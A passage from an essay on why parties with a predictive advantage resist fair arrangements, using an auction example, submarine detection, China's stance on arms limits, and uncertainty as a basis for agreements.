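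A party with a better predictor may refuse a replacement arrangement because it would lose its advantage. If Ben could predict Anna's bid for the painting, switching to a second-price rule would cost him about $125,000 in expected profit. Anna and the seller would each gain about $83,000, so together they could pay him to accept the change, but that would reward him for acquiring the predictor and encourage other bidders to get one. It would be better for the seller to change the rule without asking Ben.

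Rival states have no seller who can change the rules for them. A state that secretly learned to find its rival's submarines would have to reveal that ability before it could ask for anything in return, and the rival would then start looking for better hiding places. The state might gain more by keeping quiet than from any deal the rival could offer.

The weaker side may refuse too. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) points out that China, with more than 600 warheads, has less reason to accept limits than the United States and Russia, which are believed to have more than 5,000 each. A country with a smaller arsenal also has more to lose from inspections that reveal where its weapons are. RAND's *New START’s Expiration Will Make the World Less Safe* (2026) calls China's unlikely participation a central obstacle to a new agreement.

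These objections are weakest before anyone knows who will have the better predictor. Like people who buy insurance before a genetic test, rivals who don't yet know who will fall behind have a reason to protect whoever does. In a 2026 book, Vaynman makes the related argument that uncertainty caused by domestic political change can make arms control agreements possible. Once one side has a clear lead, the two may have to start with disclosures that reveal little. For example, a country that notifies a rival of a missile launch discloses something the rival's satellites would probably detect within minutes, and both sides benefit because a test is less likely to be mistaken for an attack.
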